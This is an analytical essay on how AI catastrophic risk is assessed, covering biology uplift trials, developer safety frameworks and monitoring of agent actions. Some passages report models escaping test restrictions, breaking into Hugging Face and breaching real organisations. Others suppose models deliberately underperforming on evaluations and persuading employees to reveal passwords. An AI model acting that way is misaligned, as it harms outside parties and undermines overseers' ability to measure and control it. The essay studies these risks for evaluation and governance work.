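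A difficult physical step can also make uplift harder to detect. Suppose AI raises the share of novices who make a workable plan from 20% to 60%, but only one in ten can do the handwork, with or without AI. The success rate would then be 2% without AI and 6% with it. AI would have tripled the number of successes, but a trial with 76 people per group would usually miss the difference. The two studies are therefore compatible with AI having a smaller effect in the laboratory and, to some extent, with the laboratory trial being too small to detect the effect.

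The safeguards did little to hold novices back in the computer-based study, where 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. That figure counts people who didn't mention a problem, so it doesn't directly measure how often the safeguards failed. Still, a trial with safeguards switched off may be fairly close to real use.

### Ten volunteers and the case for description

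*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes a smaller study in which researchers watched ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States try a three-day exercise with harmless bacteria. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model.

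On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group completed the exercise. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the ChatGPT group. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for two people in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still give its group a lead at least as large as the one on the first attempt about 26% of the time, and leads at least as large as the two later ones half the time. Staff helped participants who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

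The researchers preferred detailed description to hypothesis tests, and an observation from their preparation gives this preference some support. They tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A success rate would not have revealed this error. The error also suggests that developers could add a safeguard by training models not to give instructions for particular laboratory machines.

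But description can't replace a comparison, because an observer who sees five people struggle with ChatGPT doesn't know how much they would have struggled without it. The study's own rule of thumb bases sample size on how readily an attacker would give up. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of quitting after each failure, the rule would require at least 100 people in the AI group. Even then, if each person has a 1% chance of success, there is only a 63% chance that anyone in the group succeeds.

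A single study can measure whether AI helps people and also record how they use it. Hong and colleagues registered their main comparison in advance and collected chat logs, searches and step-by-step progress, so they could report both the uncertain effect and the places where the models misled people.

Their trial also shows a problem with the Los Alamos researchers' advice to choose a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Such a task is informative if AI makes it possible, but if almost nobody in the AI group can complete it either, as happened with most of the core sequence in Cambridge, the trial can't distinguish a useless model from a moderately useful one. It is better to divide the task into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier part, which the Los Alamos researchers also recommend.

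### Developers' own trials

AI companies also run uplift trials, though theirs are usually much smaller. They use these trials, along with benchmarks and red teaming, to decide what safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire bioweapons, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes this as one reason for the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The same paper reports that earlier uplift studies had around 8 to 10 participants.

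If a trial splits eight participants evenly into groups with and without AI, and each person passes or fails, the result is statistically significant only when everyone with AI passes and everyone without it fails. A trial this small can give a company a reason to add safeguards as a precaution, but it can't justify leaving them out. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

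Recent reports have not settled these problems. The expert exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 relied on participants' guesses instead of a control group. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small paper-based trial, without laboratory validation, that compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, another model whose weights anyone can download. That comparison can show whether Beam adds to what an attacker could already get, but not how much such models help compared with ordinary internet search, which matters for a model whose weights are public.

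Readers can judge a small trial only if the developer reports it properly. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, but they apply to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Among other things, developers should say which results would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether its members disagreed. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can review them and confirm in the report that it has done so.

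McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for uplift studies. They ask developers to explain how they chose the task, whether they consulted specialists, and which effects the study was too small to detect. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers to report participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which graded companies' reports against the STREAM standard, left out uplift studies because STREAM doesn't cover them. STREAM grades only the reporting, not the quality of the test.

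Medicine's rules for reporting clinical trials, known as CONSORT, are a suitable model for this research. Hong and colleagues followed them and published their analysis code. They also disclosed that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.

### From a safe task to a dangerous one

All these studies rely on the assumption that performance on a proxy task predicts performance on the dangerous one. The only direct check would be to have people attempt both, which would be unethical. Researchers can at least list the differences between the two tasks and consider how each difference might make the results misleading. The table does this for the Cambridge trial.

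| Feature of the trial | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| The laboratory and materials were already there | Misses any help AI gives with obtaining them, and the obstacles an attacker would meet |
| Participants did the tasks separately | Misses any help AI gives with planning and joining the stages |
| Work stopped after eight weeks | Misses successes that would have come later |
| Participants worked alone | Misses what a team with mixed skills could do |
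| Safety classifiers were off | May overstate the help available from a product with effective safeguards |

Some of these differences make the proxy easier than a real attempt and others make it harder, so nobody can correct the result by raising or lowering it.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose an indirect way to validate proxies. Researchers would describe many tasks on the same dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and check whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar safe tasks. They suggest that a proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in those results before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about a less similar task. This is a low bar, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. Drawing conclusions about a dangerous task also remains a guess, because it may differ from every safe one in ways that matter, such as the need for secrecy or the physical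 risk to the person doing it.

A proxy that predicts who will do well may not predict how much AI helps. Suppose careful people do better at both a written plan and a laboratory exercise, so scores on the two are strongly correlated. If AI raises everyone's written score by 20 points and has no effect in the laboratory, the written test will still rank people correctly, but it will show a benefit that is absent in the laboratory. Researchers should therefore check whether the effect of AI on one task predicts its effect on the other, which requires randomly assigning access to AI for both tasks.

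Evaluators can safely test part of the link between uplift on paper and uplift in a laboratory by asking people with and without AI to plan a harmless experiment and then carry it out. Comparing the Cambridge trial with the computer-based study can't replace such a test, because their participants, tasks and scoring all differed. The comparison still gives developers a reason not to treat uplift on paper as a measure of uplift in a laboratory. A paper trial that finds no effect may also miss a real one, because it may leave out the practical troubleshooting for which a person would most want help.

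### What is known about 2026 models

The models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with biological content filters switched off. On tests of expert knowledge, the model scored higher than all the human experts. It also did well on tasks that required it to act as an agent, but those results were less conclusive.

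*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on work that combines biology with programming, and leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate demonstration, o4-mini, a model from 2025, wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. Such a robot could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. But a single success in a professional laboratory doesn't show that a novice could get access to a robot, set it up and recognise a failed run.

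These are all model-level tests. No published trial appears to have measured what novices can do in a laboratory with a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since users are becoming more practised and developers can connect models to specialised biology tools. Newer models may also make fewer of the errors that hindered participants in the DNA task. But a more knowledgeable model does not improve its user's manual skill, so a large rise in benchmark scores could still come with only a small rise in completed laboratory work.

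Until someone runs a new trial, researchers could ask current models the questions that the Cambridge participants asked in 2025 and have specialists mark the replies. The Los Alamos researchers similarly recommend turning the points where people stumble in large trials into tests that evaluators can repeat on each new model. This would show which of the old obstacles remain, but it would not measure uplift, because no participants would be there to ask follow-up questions or misread the answers. If the models now choose the right DNA and materials, a new trial should recruit enough people to detect a moderate improvement on that task.

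## Why catastrophic-risk assessment stays centred on the model

AI companies base their decisions about catastrophic risk mainly on tests of the model alone, and they have built their safety policies around those tests. Trials like the one in Cambridge are still only occasional additions to them.

### What the safety policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests before every release it covers. If the scores stay below levels the company set in advance, its Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model hasn't reached a capability threshold and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI says it now releases models so often that it needs tests it can repeat quickly, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

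OpenAI has been rewriting this framework since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safety cases and model reviews the company had added by November. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The reviews take place before each model moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public.

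In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. It also publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards together. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and the company tests models for early signs of reaching them. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, which it also studies with human participants.

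The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must evaluate their models, gather information from other sources and monitor models after release. The Code lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming as suitable evaluation methods, but doesn't require an uplift study for every model. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company follows the Code, automated tests again come first. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release.

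The routine tests are at the capability layer, but many of the thresholds are at other layers. The table classifies five of the thresholds by this reference's layers.

| Threshold | Condition for reaching it | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, "High" | Novices get meaningful help with creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Human interaction |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, "High" | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Human interaction |
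| OpenAI: cybersecurity, "Critical" | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Capability |
| Anthropic: high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI systems that can reach sensitive assets and have some ability to act alone and deceive | Capability and human interaction |
| Anthropic: automated research (one of two routes) | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research | Systemic impact |

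A company can define a threshold by how much a model helps novices, then decide whether the model has reached it without observing any novices. This is a problem of construct validity. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so this problem with how companies measure risk could carry over into law.

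### If the model cannot do it

A model-level test can, in principle, reassure a developer about every user at once. In the earlier medical-advice calculation, if the model can't give a dangerous answer to any question, nobody acts on one. A trial with participants can't cover every user, because the next user may be more skilled than anyone who took part.

But an evaluator has to know that the ability is absent, not just that it failed to appear. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind this step. Evaluators must have thought of every important way the system could cause harm, they must have drawn out its full ability, and success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. For example, an AI agent's failure on a password-breaking test is reassuring only if the agent needs to break passwords, and it may be able to talk an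 employee into revealing one instead.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can consult experts on what attackers do. They see no clear way to justify them for a system acting on its own, which might find a method no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) argued more broadly that evaluators have no principled way to set an upper limit on what a model can do. At the time, users were breaking the safeguards of almost every new model within hours or days of release, even though developers had tested them extensively. OpenAI treats its own test results as a lower bound on what its models can do.

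Evaluations can easily miss rare successes. If a model completes a harmful task once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will see no success about 90% of the time. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. This matters most in computer security, where an attacker can often check each attempt with little effort. Someone who had to test each answer in a laboratory could not make 1,000 attempts.

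A model may also help with a task it can't complete. If it can do nine of ten steps and a user can do the tenth, a test that scores only the finished task will give the model zero, even though the two can complete the task together. A model's failure to do a task alone therefore doesn't prove that no user could do it with the model's help, and evaluators should score the steps separately.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that threshold, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August 2026. Barnett and Thiergart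 had warned that developers cannot reliably predict how much time will pass between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding software weaknesses and ways to exploit them, but only to a few customers it had vetted. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI was now relying on its choice of customers rather than on limits to the model's abilities, and a test of the model can't show whether that choice was sound.

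### The worst user, and harm that cannot be undone

Defenders of model-level testing point out that a catastrophe may need only one capable attacker, so an average over ordinary participants is the wrong measure. Skilled testers using a model with its refusals switched off are closer to that attacker. This is a good reason not to rely on a trial of novices alone. But whether experts or novices matter more depends on how many of each there are. Suppose 10 experts would attempt an attack, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 20% to 30%. The expected number of successes rises by one. If 10,000 novices would also attempt one, and AI raises each one's chance from 0.01% to 0.05%, the expected number rises by another four. These numbers are invented, and a developer can't find the real ones by testing its model.

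Irreversible harm is a stronger reason to test before release. Nobody should wait for an epidemic to find out whether a chatbot could help start one, and most studies at the systemic impact layer come too late. However, the policies' criteria for choosing risks also favour model tests. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if capability evaluations can measure it and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework because the risk didn't fit its criteria, and said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the change as the company no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, though OpenAI still bans political manipulation and investigates influence operations. When a company chooses risks partly because model tests can measure them,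 a good match between its tests and its list of risks doesn't show that the tests cover the risks that matter.

Speed is an advantage of model tests, since a company that releases a model every few weeks can't run a two-month laboratory trial for each one. This limits how often companies can run trials, but it isn't a reason to skip them altogether. Researchers also can't give participants dangerous tasks, but this is a weaker objection to trials because it applies to most model tests too. A developer won't have its model attack a real power station, so it also uses a proxy task and has the same trouble showing that the proxy is valid.

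The last argument is that an autonomous system may cause harm without any user, so studying users would miss the harm. This is true if "users" means customers, but the system still runs inside an organisation, where people decide what it can access, whether anyone monitors it and who can stop it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios counts this among several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers escaped their restrictions during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In these cases, tests meant to measure a danger exposed outsiders to it.

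Organisational choices contributed to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company has since cut off frontier models from the live internet during training, and it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs that need it. These changes make a repeat of the incident less likely, but they would not alter a model's score on a test of hacking ability.

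The rules for applying safeguards were also in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that in February safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out protections that its framework required for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model with high cyber ability could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could. The models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly worked on their own for days. Even with perfect measurements of GPT-5.3-Codex, an evaluator might not have known which protections OpenAI would apply, because that depended on how people interpreted the framework.

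Capability still mattered in these incidents. Like the accidents Leveson describes, the breach needed both a capable model and a poorly sealed environment. A weaker model in the same environment would probably have harmed nobody, and a strong one would have found it much harder to get out of a sealed environment. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies' own accounts. Even so, a risk assessment of the model alone would have missed the environment's part in causing the breach.

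### The same ability in a different world

Defences change a risk in much the same way. Suppose a model finds 600 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers get a similar model soon afterwards. If the maintainers can repair 100 flaws a week, they finish in 6 weeks and the average flaw stays open for about 3. If they can repair only 20 a week, they finish in 30 weeks and the average flaw stays open for about 15. The model has the same score in both cases, but attackers have five times as long to exploit the flaws.

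Such differences are the basis of the sociotechnical argument about catastrophic risk. Chen and Metcalf include "catastrophic injury to humanity" among the harms for which regulators focus too much on technical fixes. They quote Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who wrote in *Science* in 2023 that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. "Only" seems too strong, since a company that discovers a dangerous ability can withhold the model without any study of society. The claim is more convincing when companies want to release such models anyway, because they then have to judge who should have access, how quickly others can repair what the model exposes, and whether the people overseeing it will notice when something goes wrong.

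Anthropic's policy contains a version of the same argument. Anthropic no longer promises to hold its models to a fixed level of risk regardless of what competitors do. Its reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers. If that is right, no developer can estimate that danger by evaluating only its own models.

### Catastrophes that no single model causes

The catastrophes discussed so far are single events, such as an attack or an escape. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken a society's institutions. Eventually, a shock that the society would once have survived causes it to collapse. The harms could include manipulation, cyberattacks and a loss of trust in information. Each might be tolerable alone, and no single system would be responsible for the outcome.

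*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require an attack. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and voters. If AI systems take over more of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. The effects could reinforce one another. For example, companies that employ few people might use their wealth to influence the law, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue might have little reason to resist.

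A test of one model can miss a danger of this sort. Suppose three emergency services each depend on an AI dispatcher that fails 1% of the time. If they use unrelated systems that fail independently, all three will be down together one time in a million. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, they will be down together one time in a hundred. An evaluator who tests any one dispatcher will find a 1% failure rate in both cases. The extra danger comes from the services sharing a model, which only someone looking at all three would see.

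An accumulative catastrophe is still much harder to study than misuse. Nobody has observed one caused by AI, and a theory in which many small harms add up can seem to fit almost any bad news. People can also adapt, for example by passing laws or going back to older methods. These are good reasons to be unsure how likely such a catastrophe is, but they don't justify relying on tests that couldn't detect it. They also make it more urgent to decide in advance which observations would count for or against the theory. One might be whether a hospital or tax office can still work for a week without its AI systems.

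### What a wider assessment would include

Uplift trials could take place on fixed dates, say twice a year, with the latest models from several companies. Developers would have no say in when a trial happens, and the results would form a series. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to run such studies with national AI safety institutes, which could pool the results and look for trends across the industry. They also want funders to pay for studies that follow the same users from one generation of models to the next, and to keep small, quick grants ready for when a model shows an unexpected jump in ability. A company may release a much stronger model the week after a scheduled trial, so a sharp rise in model-level scores should trigger an extra trial.

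The people who oversee AI systems also need testing. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and that an automatic monitor flags 95% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and, usually, one dangerous one. A reviewer who has rejected hundreds of false alarms may well reject a real one too. If reviewers dismiss 40% of the real alarms, the system stops only 57% of dangerous actions. Airports measure this kind of lapse by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that baggage screeners see. AI companies could add simulated dangerous actions to reviewers' queues. If reviewers caught 80 out of 100 of these, the company could estimate their detection rate to within about 8 percentage points.

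Exercises with emergency services would measure what happens after prevention fails. A health service could measure how long its doctors take to recognise and report an unusual outbreak, and an electricity company how long its staff take to restore power after a simulated attack. Participants wouldn't have to learn how to cause the emergency. A risk assessment needs to estimate both how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and the exercises would help only with the damage.

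Governments could track other signs of resilience between exercises, such as how quickly organisations repair known software flaws. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes a recent OpenAI proposal that would depend on such measurements. The company wants leading developers to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, and to revise these limits as safety, cyber defence and human abilities improve. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Because perplexity is a model-level measure, deciding when to revise the limits would also require measuring cyber defences and human abilities.

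Developers can't do all of this themselves. A company controls its model and its own reviewers, but not hospitals or electricity networks, and it shouldn't be the only judge of whether society is ready for its products. It could still state its assumptions about those institutions. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, subject to review by outside experts. The assumptions they list are about the tests, but a safety case could also include assumptions such as "reviewers will notice most real alarms" or "maintainers will repair these flaws within a month", so that other people could check them.

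### When a reassuring study becomes an excuse

Considering evidence from beyond model tests also gives a company more ways to argue that a dangerous model is safe. It could run a trial in which users get little from the model, then cite the result as a reason to remove safeguards required on the basis of model tests. This is a realistic concern because the policies already let companies weaken safeguards for some reasons outside the model. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its protection stronger than the other developer's.

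The simplest approach is to let evidence about users justify adding safeguards but never removing them. If a model can do something dangerous when tested alone, the company keeps the safeguards, whatever a trial with users finds. If the model seems safe alone but people achieve something dangerous with it, the company adds safeguards. This rule mainly burdens legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions a filter keeps blocking.

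Suppose that model tests flag 100 models over several years, and that 10 of them would actually help attackers. A good trial clears 95% of the harmless models and wrongly clears 20% of the dangerous ones. If companies could remove safeguards after a reassuring trial, they would lift needless restrictions on about 86 harmless models but leave 2 dangerous models unprotected. That might be acceptable if the risk were petty fraud, but 2 is far too many if the risk is an epidemic. A trial would need to miss far fewer dangerous models before anyone should use it to relax safeguards against an epidemic.
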